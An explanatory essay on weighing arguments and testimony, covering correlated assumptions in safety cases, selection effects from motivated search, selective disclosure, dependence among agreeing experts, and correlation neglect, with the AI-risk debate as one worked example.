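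A second argument of a different kind is useful because more evidence of one kind eventually stops helping. If software passes 4,603 realistic tests without a failure, an engineer can be 99% confident that it will fail less than once in a thousand demands. But this assumes that the tests resemble real use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, the engineer's doubt rises from 1% to about 2%, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 1%.

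Bloomfield and Littlewood worked out how much a second leg helps when the assumptions of both legs may be false together. Let *d* be the doubt that remains about the safety claim when a leg's assumptions are true, and *j* the chance that both legs' assumptions are false. If the claim is treated as false whenever both sets of assumptions are, and two sound legs are counted as no better than one, then

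doubt about the claim ≤ *d*(1 − *j*) + *j*

With one leg, *j* is the chance that that leg's assumptions are false. Suppose that this chance and *d* are both 10%. One leg then gives at least 81% confidence, and adding a second has the following effect.

| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Guaranteed confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
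| 1% (as if they failed independently) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

The second leg adds nothing if its assumptions fail exactly when the first leg's do. At best, it removes the doubt about assumptions and leaves the 10% doubt about the evidence.

Legs of different kinds can give more confidence. Suppose one leg is statistical testing and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, the document that defines what it should do. If the specification is right, the proof leaves no doubt. With the same 10% figures and independent assumptions, testing alone gives 81% confidence, the proof alone gives 90%, and both together give 98.1%. But if the two sets of assumptions always fail together, adding the tests to the proof leaves confidence at 90%.

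Independence is hard to believe in practice. If engineers discover that their tests didn't resemble real use, they have reason to think they misunderstood the system and may also have written the specification wrongly. Bloomfield and Littlewood also point to a study of physicists' measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. For more than a century the physicists overestimated their accuracy, even though the measurements came from various people and laboratories.

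Engineers can try to choose a second argument whose assumptions are likely to hold if those of the first fail. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such an argument will probably need more evidence to reach the same confidence, because it avoids the convenient assumptions.

In a more detailed model, combining different kinds of argument also reduces doubt, but by much less when their assumptions tend to be wrong together. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) combines a testing leg with a proof leg. The proof depends on the specification, and the testing depends on the "oracle", the method for deciding whether each test result is correct. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. However, that example assumes a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, which is lower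 than the 17.5% chance if they were independent. In another example, the chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if they were independent. Testing alone then leaves 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2%.

In a third example, an expert is less confident that the software is safe enough after both legs succeed than after the tests alone. The expert starts out 80% confident. On its own, a successful proof would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. But if both succeed, the expert ends up 96.7% confident.

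Trying to prove the system correct against a correct specification would have exposed a fault in more than 99% of systems like this one, while Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any system will pass against an incorrect specification. The successful proof is therefore evidence that the specification is wrong, and it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, when the specification is wrong, the test oracle is usually wrong too, and a wrong oracle would have missed any failures in the tests.

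Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the numbers needed for this result look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts ever hold such beliefs. But a reader can still ask whether an argument that looks good would have looked just as good if a shared assumption were false.

### Mapping the premises

A reader with a list of arguments can't usually calculate any of these probabilities, but can look for the places where the arguments might fail together. Suppose a town is considering a tram line, and its supporters give six reasons to think that it will repay its cost:

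1. The expected number of passengers will bring in enough fares.
2. Developers will build houses along the route and contribute money.
3. Worsening traffic will push drivers onto the tram.
4. Shops near the stops will gain customers and pay more tax.
5. A tram in a nearby town repaid its cost.
6. The bus that follows the same route is always full.

The first step is to write down what each argument needs to be true, including any unstated premises. These are easier to find if you imagine that the tram has lost money and ask what went wrong. A defence lawyer does something similar when looking for an innocent explanation that fits all the evidence.

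It also helps to check that each item is an argument for the conclusion. If the supporters had added "the government will approve the line", they would have named a condition that the whole plan depends on, not a seventh reason to expect a profit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, changed their method partly because of this difference. They used to multiply the confidence in all the claims supporting a conclusion, or add up the doubts if the claims were correlated. Under both rules, every additional claim lowered confidence in the conclusion, even when the claims supported each other. They now treat claims differently depending on how independent they are and which concerns each one removes.

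The next step is to mark the premises that recur. Premises that nobody seriously doubts, such as that people will still live in the town, can be left out, because including them would put every argument in the same group.

| Argument | Town grows as forecast | Nearby town is similar | Bus passengers will switch | Builder's price is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fares | yes | | | yes |
| 2. Houses | yes | | | yes |
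| 3. Traffic | yes | | | yes |
| 4. Shops | yes | | | yes |
| 5. Nearby tram | | yes | | yes |
| 6. Full bus | | | yes | yes |

The reader then asks what single discovery would defeat most of the list. Suppose the growth forecast depends on a factory that a company plans to open. If the company cancels it, the first four arguments fail, even though each covers a different subject (fares, houses, traffic and shops). The other two survive, so the list has three groups.

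If each argument has a likelihood ratio of 2, counting all six separately gives 64 to 1, as naive multiplication did for the six arguments about AI. Counting each group once gives 8 to 1, or 89%. This slightly underweights the first group, because four arguments are less likely to all fail for separate reasons than one is to fail. But it is more accurate than 64 to 1 if the growth forecast is their main possible flaw.

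The last column is more worrying because every argument depends on the builder's price. If the line costs three times as much as promised, all three groups fail together, and extra groups would give no protection. A reader with only an afternoon for research should find out how often tram builders keep to their prices.

Two people may draw the map differently. One might think that the argument from the full bus also depends on the growth forecast, because there are plenty of passengers only while the town is growing. Drawing the map both ways shows how much the disagreement matters. The odds are 8 to 1 with three groups but 4 to 1 with two.

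Even a perfect map of the premises would not show where the list of arguments came from. If all six came from the tram builder's brochure, their source should be recorded in a separate column, because a company selling trams would have looked for six good arguments whether or not the line would be profitable.

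## How motivated search produces plausible arguments

*Motivated search* means looking for arguments for a conclusion chosen in advance. For example, a company that sells trams can always find enough arguments to fill a brochure. Someone there starts with the conclusion that a tram line will repay its cost, then looks for reasons. When one idea doesn't work, they try another, and they stop once the page is full.

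Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the dangers of AI, invented a starker case. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. Various signs hint at which one. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B, leaving out any that favour box A.

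Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and an arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page because the side favoring box B paid more. Nothing the arguer then writes above that conclusion can make it more likely to be right, because it would have been the same wherever the diamond was. An honest investigator might list all the signs on both boxes and then write "85% for box B". The two pages could look alike, but the investigator would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

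The signs the arguer lists may all be real, though. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* asks what a buyer should believe if the buyer can't see the boxes and the arguer may legally leave things out but not lie. The buyer then has only *filtered evidence*, meaning evidence someone presents because of the side it supports.

A simpler puzzle in the same essay concerns a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky points out that the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

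| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Looked for three heads, and picked them at random from all the heads | 59% |
| Reported every head | 6% |

Under the last rule, the other seven flips must have been tails. Under the middle rule, the listener learns only that there were at least three heads, which happens 70% of the time even with a coin that favours tails.

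### What a clever arguer's case is worth

A hired advocate's case can still be evidence. Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied to him that a convincing case is hard to make, and usually harder if the conclusion is false. One of them compared two cases against a man accused of murder. In the first, ten named witnesses saw the killing and several security cameras recorded it. In the second, the evidence is that the accused once got into a fight at school. Both prosecutors may have decided on the man's guilt in advance, but people who prosecute the innocent seldom find evidence as strong as the first prosecutor's. If the school fight is the best evidence the second prosecutor can find, the jury should become less confident of guilt.

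Each view is right under some conditions. Which one applies depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely the arguer is to find a case this good if the conclusion is true than if it is false. If the boxes have so many signs that the arguer could fill a page for either one, the ratio is 1 and the page is no evidence. The arguer's opinion is also no evidence to a buyer who has already examined both boxes. But if the arguer would run short of material when defending a false conclusion, the ratio is above 1, and a full page is some evidence.

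A long enough search for arguments that support a conclusion will turn up plausible ones whose flaws the reader can't see. The search doesn't matter when the reader can check an argument completely. Mathematicians, for example, usually set out to prove theorems they already believe, and this doesn't make their proofs worse.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. People annoyed by an argument usually know the best points on their own side already. A new point from their opponents gives them no reason to expect more unheard points in their own favour, so they have to count it as evidence. People should be suspicious when they are hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side.

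### Ten arguments out of a hundred

Suppose an advocate tries 100 arguments for a conclusion. Each argument independently has a 20% chance of looking plausible to the reader if the conclusion is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The advocate picks ten of the plausible ones at random and prints them.

A reader who examines the ten and finds no flaw might give each a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiply, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. That would be correct if the advocate had chosen ten arguments blindly and they had all turned out well. But the reader has really learned that at least ten candidates out of 100 looked plausible. The chance of this is 99.8% if the conclusion is true and 54.9% if it is false, so

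likelihood ratio = 0.998 / 0.549 = 1.8

A reader who started at even odds should now be about 65% confident, not 99.9%.

None of these ten arguments shares a flaw with another, and a map of their premises would show ten separate groups. The reader would still be badly misled, because the map omits the arguments that the advocate discarded. The value of the ten depends heavily on how many were discarded.

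| Candidates tried | Likelihood ratio of ten printed arguments |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 363 |
| 50 | 23 |
| 100 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 1.004 |

With 200 candidates, the advocate is almost certain to find ten whether or not the conclusion is true.

Readers rarely know how many candidates an advocate tried, and trusting the advocate helps less than one might expect. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the advocate tried only ten, and puts the chance that it was 100 at 1%. The ratio is still only 1.8, because even for a true conclusion, ten out of ten candidates would look plausible only about once in ten million times. Seeing ten plausible arguments is therefore strong evidence of a long search.

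The reader also needs to know why the advocate stopped at ten. If the brochure had room for only ten, the advocate may have found more. If the advocate tried 100 arguments and printed every one that looked plausible, the ten are evidence against the conclusion by about 39 to 1, because about twenty should have looked plausible if the conclusion were true. Fifteen would slightly favour the conclusion, and twenty would favour it by about 85 to 1. Each additional plausible argument multiplies the ratio in favour by 2.25, since it replaces an implausible one.

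The strength of the evidence also depends on how well the reader catches bad arguments. If an expert would find only 1% of the candidates for a false conclusion plausible, instead of 10%, then finding ten out of 100 plausible would favour the conclusion by about 13 million to 1. That figure assumes the candidates are independent, and any realistic chance of a shared flaw would greatly reduce it. It still shows why the prosecutor with ten witnesses and several cameras is convincing, since few searches, however long, could produce such evidence against an innocent person.

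This kind of search can happen without anyone being dishonest. A hundred people could each sincerely try one argument, drop it if it fails and publish it if it works, and the published arguments would look just like the advocate's ten. Language models that write arguments on request make such searches easier.

### When interested parties reveal enough

Economists have studied when a reader can learn the truth from people who want to influence them. In the standard case, those people have evidence that they can show or hide but cannot fake. Suppose restaurants receive hygiene grades from A to D and may choose whether to display them. At first, customers assume that a restaurant showing no grade is average, so restaurants with an A or a B display theirs. An empty window then means a C or a D, which gives restaurants with a C a reason to display theirs too. Only restaurants with a D still show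 no grade, and customers can infer that an empty window means a D. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether decision makers need competing advocates. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically, knows which facts are relevant and knows what each party wants. Such a person can ask what an advocate would have shown if the facts were better. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less knowledge and sophistication, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

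Courts rely on motivated search by both sides. Yudkowsky says that most legal systems rest on the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person. Together, the prosecution and the defence have a motive to present all the evidence. In the auction, two clever arguers would be almost as good as one honest investigator. But the auction question has only two possible answers, and Yudkowsky thinks that many real questions have more than two sides, and answers that opponents shouting at each other are unlikely to find.

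Open debates fall short of these conditions in other ways too. A customer knows that every restaurant has exactly one grade, but a reader doesn't know how many arguments an advocate tried, and an advocate with a hundred arguments can't expect anyone to read them all. Opposing advocates may differ in numbers, skill and money. They may not know about the arguments that would hurt their opponents most, and many readers hear only one side.

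*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies this last problem. In its model, a sender knows the true state of the world and has *N* pieces of imperfect evidence about it, but can show the receiver at most *K*. The sender wants the receiver to believe that the state is as high as possible, and in equilibrium shows the *K* most favourable pieces. If *K* stays fixed while *N* grows, the receiver's conclusion eventually has almost no connection with the truth, because every sender has *K* highly favourable pieces to show, whatever the true state. The advocate who can present ten arguments out of 200 candidates is nearly at that point.

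But at first, a larger *N* doesn't always make the search less informative, because failing to find a plausible argument after more tries is stronger evidence against the conclusion. If an advocate tries one candidate argument and finds it implausible, the likelihood ratio is 0.89, which barely weakens the case. If the advocate tries ten and none looks plausible, the ratio is 0.31.

Selection can make evidence more informative if the reader knows about it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that this happens with some kinds of random error, including errors that follow a bell curve. If a researcher runs an experiment ten times and reports the highest result, that result is too high on average, but it varies only about 59% as much as a single result would. If the reader knows there were ten runs, and only then, they can subtract the average excess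 and get a better estimate than one honest run would have given. This doesn't work well for arguments that a reader judges only as plausible or not. An argument can't be rated higher than plausible, so a long search will fill a page with plausible arguments whether or not the conclusion is true.

Farina and colleagues tested their model in a laboratory, with senders who could show at most one signal or at most three. The senders had either exactly that many signals to choose from, or ten, or fifty, and everyone knew how many. As the model predicts, senders with more signals showed better ones, and receivers discounted them more, though not enough. Receivers made mistakes of about the same size when the sender had hidden bad evidence as when the sender had selected good evidence, but selection did more harm because it was much more common. Requiring senders to show the maximum number of signals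 would do little to stop selection, since senders with plenty to choose from already show that many.

Contrary to the model's prediction, a minority of senders consistently withheld their high signals when the true state was low, apparently because they didn't want to deceive anyone. Senders as a whole therefore revealed more than they would have if everyone had been purely strategic. An argument from an advocate with such scruples is stronger evidence than the calculation with 100 candidates implies, but a reader has to find out which advocates have them.

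### Do people allow for what they don't see?

In Farina and colleagues' experiment, receivers had to work out what a self-interested sender would do. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) removed that difficulty by using computer players that followed a fixed rule known to everyone.

The computer drew fifteen numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of all fifteen. Six of the numbers served as clues, one for the participant and one for each of five computer players. Players with clues above 100 joined one group and those with clues below 100 joined another. Participants saw the clues of everyone in their own group, plus a few from the other group if their own was too small. They knew that any player whose clue they couldn't see was in the other group.

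In one round, a participant with a clue of 130 saw three other clues of 130, 150 and 110. The average of the four is 130. But the two missing players must have had clues below 100. Such clues average 70, so including them lowers the average of the six to 110. The best estimate also allows for the nine numbers that nobody saw, which should average 100. This brings it to 104, and the true answer was 106.

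Participants tended either to allow fully for the missing clues or to ignore them completely. Most of those who ignored them gave exactly the naive answer, 130 in this round, so they had calculated carefully but from the wrong numbers. Yet when Enke asked directly what a missing clue was likely to be, a large majority knew.

Drawing participants' attention to the players they couldn't see, without telling them what to do about it, led most of them to correct fully. Hardly anyone changed their estimate after seeing the answers of two other participants with the same information, even when the others disagreed, and those who had ignored the missing clues were fairly confident in their method. In a separate experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* found a similar failure to account for what is left unsaid. Senders who could reveal two attributes revealed more bad news than senders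 who could reveal only one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they left one out. But receivers were no more suspicious than when senders could reveal only one attribute.

Enke's participants had no stake in whether the answer was high or low, but people often care which side of an argument wins. This may affect whether they notice that two pieces of evidence are really one. Bolte and Fan (2022) tested this in *Motivated Mislearning* by giving people news about their own intelligence that might be a repeat.

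Participants took a short IQ test and then received two signals about whether they had scored in the top half. Each signal came from a report that was right two-thirds of the time. The second signal was equally likely to come from a new report or to repeat the first. Two matching signals make a repeat more likely, so someone who initially thought they had an even chance of being in the top half should then put the probability that the second signal is new at 36%. In a control group, the signals were about a randomly drawn ball, which participants had no reason to care about.

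The main results come from the 898 people who received two matching signals. Participants generally put too high a probability on the second signal being new, and this error was about 4 percentage points larger when the signals were flattering than when they were unflattering. The control group showed no such gap. The effect is small and the evidence for it isn't strong. The difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Flattery made no clear difference when participants simply guessed whether the second signal was new or repeated, and it had no significant effect on their final beliefs about their scores. Bolte and Fan suggest that the bias could build up with more than two signals, but they didn't test this.

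### Declining to be persuaded

A reader who can't tell how long an advocate searched for arguments, and who is bad at correcting for it anyway, could refuse to change their mind. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends a limited version of this policy in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals, for several more rounds. This ended when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood can't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor all at once.

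At most one of these theories of ancient history could be true, so there must often be convincing arguments for false ones. Alexander concluded that false arguments in this field are as convincing as true ones to someone without specialist training, so for that person a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. He now accepts the views of archaeology professors on ancient history without weighing the arguments.

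Other readers can run the same test. After reading a persuasive case, they can look for an equally skilled case for an incompatible conclusion. If that case also persuades them, persuasiveness is weak evidence of truth in that field. The test measures how easily someone can make a good case for a false conclusion, which the advocate with 100 candidates keeps hidden.

Alexander cites medicine as a field that has turned this caution into something useful. Doctors are often slow to act on exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong. They wait for repeated studies and for institutions to review all of them. Such a review also includes the studies that failed, if researchers have published them.

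Alexander admits that the policy protects whatever a person happened to believe first. In circles where the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange, someone who refuses to listen to strange arguments will go on believing in astrology. People who follow arguments to odd conclusions are more likely to become cranks, or even terrorists, but Alexander thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. If nobody took unfamiliar arguments seriously, people would ignore a true warning about a new danger along with the false ones.

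The policy also requires someone trustworthy to defer to. A reader puzzled by Velikovsky can turn to experts who largely agree, but specialists disagree widely about whether AI could cause human extinction. The policy is meant for arguments that a reader can't assess. Alexander trusts ordinary reasoning in most other cases, and a reader who refuses to look at test results or a checkable proof has taken the policy too far.

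### Who searched harder in the AI debate

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to very high estimates of the risk from AI, partly on the grounds that a small and intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments about advanced AI, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against them. Members of Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared the situation to Christian apologetics, since Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. Someone who finds the case for AI risk absurd will probably work on something else, so the best arguments against it may never be written.

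The imbalance can arise in a community whose members are all honest, and Sempere was not accusing anyone of hiding evidence. Medieval theologians, for example, produced many proofs of God's existence without any conspiracy.

Sempere also pointed to a related effect that Philip Trammell described. Suppose an argument has five steps, each step persuades 80% of the people who hear it, and the rest stop listening. Out of 100 people, about 41 hear the fifth step and 33 accept it. So about 80% of the people who hear the whole argument believe it, although two-thirds of the original 100 do not. When someone objects to a step, believers can also reply that most people who heard that step accepted it. The people who stopped listening rejected different steps, and none of them stayed long enough to develop their objection.

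Rob Bensinger, who worked in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers the danger extreme, gave several replies. One was that people in this community look for flaws in their own arguments much more than apologists do. Bensinger also thought that critics might have spent more effort in total, but less deeply, for example by trying to win an argument at work or writing a popular article.

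Bensinger's main reply was that the field is old enough for people to have searched thoroughly on both sides. Even if one side had worked ten times as hard, the imbalance would matter much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth, because few important points would be left to find. Readers could examine the existing arguments instead of wondering about missing ones.

Sempere answered that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to show that MIRI was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a list of reasons for optimism he had published in 2018, but another commenter thought one such post counted for little beside everything MIRI had written about the danger. Bensinger then warned that nobody could ever persuade Sempere that the danger was high if he assumed that anyone who gave mostly arguments for it was filtering, and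 that anyone who gave equal numbers on each side didn't really believe it. Sempere accepted some of this risk, but said that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still count.

A later LessWrong discussion, *but have they engaged with the arguments*, shows how hard it is to judge the critics' effort from inside the community. One commenter had lost confidence in critics because they had engaged with the arguments badly, although some recent critics had done better. Another agreed that poor criticism was some evidence for the arguments, but thought the selection effect was still important. People who reject a view after a quick look will usually criticise it less well than people who have studied it for years, even if they are right to reject it.

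Sempere and Bensinger both argued from impressions of how much work each side had done, and neither could say how many arguments people had tried and abandoned. If Bensinger's main reply is right and both sides have searched so thoroughly that few important arguments are missing, each would probably have found ten plausible ones whether it was right or wrong, just as the advocate with 200 candidates would. The length of either list would then be almost no evidence of who was right, and a reader would have to judge the arguments on their content. Sempere himself put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%, far below the estimates he was criticising but high enough that he still considered the risk important.

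## What it is worth that many people accept a conclusion

Readers who can't judge an argument can still ask who accepts it. If five researchers who have studied a question all reach the same conclusion, their agreement looks like evidence. Each researcher's opinion has a likelihood ratio, just as an argument does.

Suppose all five researchers learned the argument for their conclusion from the same book. A reader hasn't read the book, but knows what its author concluded and thinks that this alone makes the conclusion 70% probable. Philosophers disagree about how much the five researchers' agreement should raise that probability, and the answer depends on facts that the reader can't learn from a list of their names.

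### Followers who add nothing

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone who knows little about a subject should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman pointed out that the extra believers on the larger side may add no information about which side is right. The extreme case is a *non-discriminating reflector*, a follower who would repeat the leader's view whether it was right or wrong, as a guru's disciple might.

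Once the leader has accepted a conclusion H, the likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement is

P(follower accepts H | leader accepts H, H is true) / P(follower accepts H | leader accepts H, H is false)

A non-discriminating reflector is certain to accept what the source says, whether it is true or false. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so the ratio is 1, and even a hundred such followers add no evidence. If the five researchers would have believed anything the book said, their agreement should leave the reader at 70%.

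Followers' agreement counts as evidence if they are less likely to agree when the leader is wrong, even if they don't work in isolation. Suppose each researcher would accept the book's conclusion 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 1.5. If the researchers' checks are independent of one another, five acceptances multiply the odds by about 7.6, which raises the reader's confidence from 70% to 95%.

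Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that judging a view by how many people hold it is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement can be some evidence even when people didn't reach it independently. A follower who never questions a leader's conclusions may have chosen the leader carefully. Similarly, if researchers are good at telling reliable authors from unreliable ones, their trust in an author is informative even if they checked nothing in the author's book.

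As an example with invented numbers, suppose the book answers a yes-or-no question on which the reader started with no opinion. The author is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time, so the book's conclusion has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose also that a researcher is twice as likely to trust a good author as a poor one. If one researcher trusts this author, the chance that the author is good rises from 50% to 67%, and the chance that the conclusion is right rises to 77%. If five researchers independently decide to trust the author, the chance that the conclusion is right rises to 89%.

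So Coady's point can matter a great deal. But no number of trusting researchers can raise the reader's confidence above 90%, because even a good author is wrong one time in ten. And if the five read and believed the book only because the same lecturer recommended it, then only the lecturer chose the author. If the lecturer chooses authors no better than a researcher does, the reader's confidence should rise no higher than 77%.

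### Does dependence matter at all?

In 2010 the philosopher Thomas Kelly wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Adam Elga, who disagrees with Kelly about how people should respond to disagreement, called a similar principle "completely uncontroversial". By that standard, the five researchers' opinions should persuade the reader only to the extent that they are independent of the book and of each other.

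Jennifer Lackey challenged this in 2013. She considered several definitions of "dependent" and argued that none of them makes the principle true. Her argument depends on how people use their source. If the five researchers read the book critically and compared it with what they already knew, then five people have checked its argument and accepted it. Their agreement is some evidence for the conclusion, even though all five got their belief from the book.

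Lackey agrees that people who simply parroted the book add nothing, but she thinks this is because they formed their beliefs irrationally, so dependence isn't needed to explain it. She limits the principle to *epistemic peers*, people who have equally good evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Someone who would repeat any book, however bad, isn't the peer of someone who thinks about the evidence.

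In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with an example about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn uses a method based on how a chicken moves its head. Millions of others use one based on how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges one chicken female, and the others all judge it male.

An onlooker should still think the chicken equally likely to be male or female. All the people using the strut method were bound to give the same answer, so a million of them provide exactly as much evidence as one. This is true even if each of the millions discovered the method alone. Lackey's explanation for parrots doesn't work here, because these people are careful, rational and as reliable as Dawn.

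The same could be true of the five researchers. If they all learned a method from the book and applied it correctly to the same data, their conclusions would count as one opinion.

### How predictable was the agreement?

On Barnett's own account, a second opinion depends completely on a first, and adds nothing to it, if someone who knew the first opinion and how both people think could have predicted the second with certainty.

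This also explains what is right in Coady's objection. A researcher's agreement is evidence if the reader doesn't know whether the researcher trusts the author, because it suggests that the researcher checked the author's record and approved of it. Once the reader knows that the researcher trusts the author completely, the agreement adds nothing, because it was certain to follow. A researcher who had checked the record and approved of it but never read the book would be equally good evidence.

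An opinion can be hard to predict and still add no evidence. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die before copying a neighbour's exam answer, and writes the opposite answer if it lands on six. The student is right fairly often if the neighbour is, but to someone who has already seen the neighbour's answer, the student's answer only shows how the die landed. A researcher who rejects half of all books because of their prose style is likewise no more informative about a particular book's conclusion than one who accepts everything. A researcher's acceptance is evidence for a conclusion only if the researcher was more likely to object if it was false, which is what Goldman's ratio measures.

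Barnett calculates what a second opinion is worth when two people are each right five times in six. One opinion makes the conclusion 83% probable. If the second person copies the first, the probability stays at 83%. If their errors are independent, both are right 25 times in 36 and both are wrong once in 36, so when they agree, the probability that they are right is 25/26, or 96%.

Agreement can be worth even more than that if people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two people are each right five times in six, but never both wrong. Then they are right whenever they agree. Barnett admits that this case is extreme, but a milder version is realistic for people with complementary skills. If a statistician and a historian both accept the book's argument, that may be better evidence than the agreement of two statisticians who have never met.

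The opposite can happen to people who learned from the same source. Barnett gives the example of students whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly. The students don't copy from each other, but they tend to get the same questions wrong. A book can have this effect too, because its readers learn which questions to ask as well as what to conclude.

The earlier figure of 7.6 for the five researchers left this out. Suppose each of them still accepts a true conclusion 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. But now, if the conclusion is false, there is an even chance that the book's way of framing the question hides the flaw. The researchers then accept the argument 90% of the time, just as if it were sound. If the flaw is visible, they accept it only 30% of the time. The joint ratio is

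0.9⁵ / (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵) = 2.0

The five researchers now raise the reader's confidence from 70% to 82%, not 95%. The first researcher alone has a ratio of 1.5, and adding more researchers can't raise the combined ratio above 2.

The reader also needs to know who read the book and wasn't persuaded. In the version with independent checks, each rejection has a ratio of one-quarter (10% against 40%), so two rejections would more than cancel the five acceptances.

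### Majorities that share their evidence

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is more than one-half and their votes are independent given the right answer, the probability that the majority is right is

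Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. When *p* is above one-half, the probability that the majority is right rises with *n* and approaches 1, so a large group can be almost infallible even if each member is only slightly better than a coin toss. If *p* is below one-half, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

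Voters who have read the same books and newspapers don't meet the condition of independence. In 2013 Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann replaced it with a weaker condition, which requires votes to be independent only once we fix the right answer and all the common causes of people's opinions, including the evidence everyone has seen. Bigger majorities are still more reliable under suitable assumptions about competence, but their reliability usually approaches the probability that the common causes favour the right answer, rather than certainty.

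Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and each person votes the way it points 70% of the time. Each person is then right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The table compares majority votes among such people with majority votes among independent people who are also right 62% of the time.

| Number of people | Majority right, independent | Majority right, shared evidence |
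|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

When five people judge the same evidence, most of the risk of a wrong conclusion is that they will misread it, and a majority vote reduces that risk. With 101 people, the majority almost certainly reads the evidence correctly, and nearly all the remaining risk is that the evidence is misleading. If a hundred people have read a book and most of them accept its conclusion, the book's evidence probably supports it. But their agreement hardly helps to show whether the author left something out.

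### How people count

Most people don't make these corrections, even when they can see the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this by asking participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but inaccurate estimate. In one round, the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer based on these estimates was their average, 7.75.

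One group of participants saw those four numbers. The other group saw computer A's 12 and the reports of three intermediaries, 10.5, 11 and 6. Each intermediary had averaged A's number with that of one other computer. Participants knew this, so they could work out the original numbers. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, for example, gives computer B's 9. Someone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would give computer A far too much weight and answer 9.88.

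Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer by how far it had moved from the best answer towards the naive one:

neglect score = (answer − best answer) / (naive answer − best answer)

A score of 0 means that the participant allowed fully for the overlap, and 1 means that they ignored it. In this round, an answer of 9.2 scores 0.68. Enke and Zimmermann found that the median score over the whole experiment was also 0.68 for the 47 people who saw the overlapping reports, compared with 0.05 for the 47 who saw the separate estimates.

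Tripling the rewards for accuracy made almost no difference, and people didn't improve over the ten rounds. But when Enke and Zimmermann simplified the task, the median score with overlapping reports fell to 0.00. Answers still varied widely, so some people still went wrong. In the original task, the median was also 0.00 among people advised to work out the average of the computers' own estimates, and 0.09 among people told only to think carefully about what the intermediaries did.

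So most participants could do the arithmetic but didn't see that they needed to. Nearly everyone did correct the numbers when the intermediaries passed on separate estimates multiplied by 1.5, so they weren't taking every number at face value.

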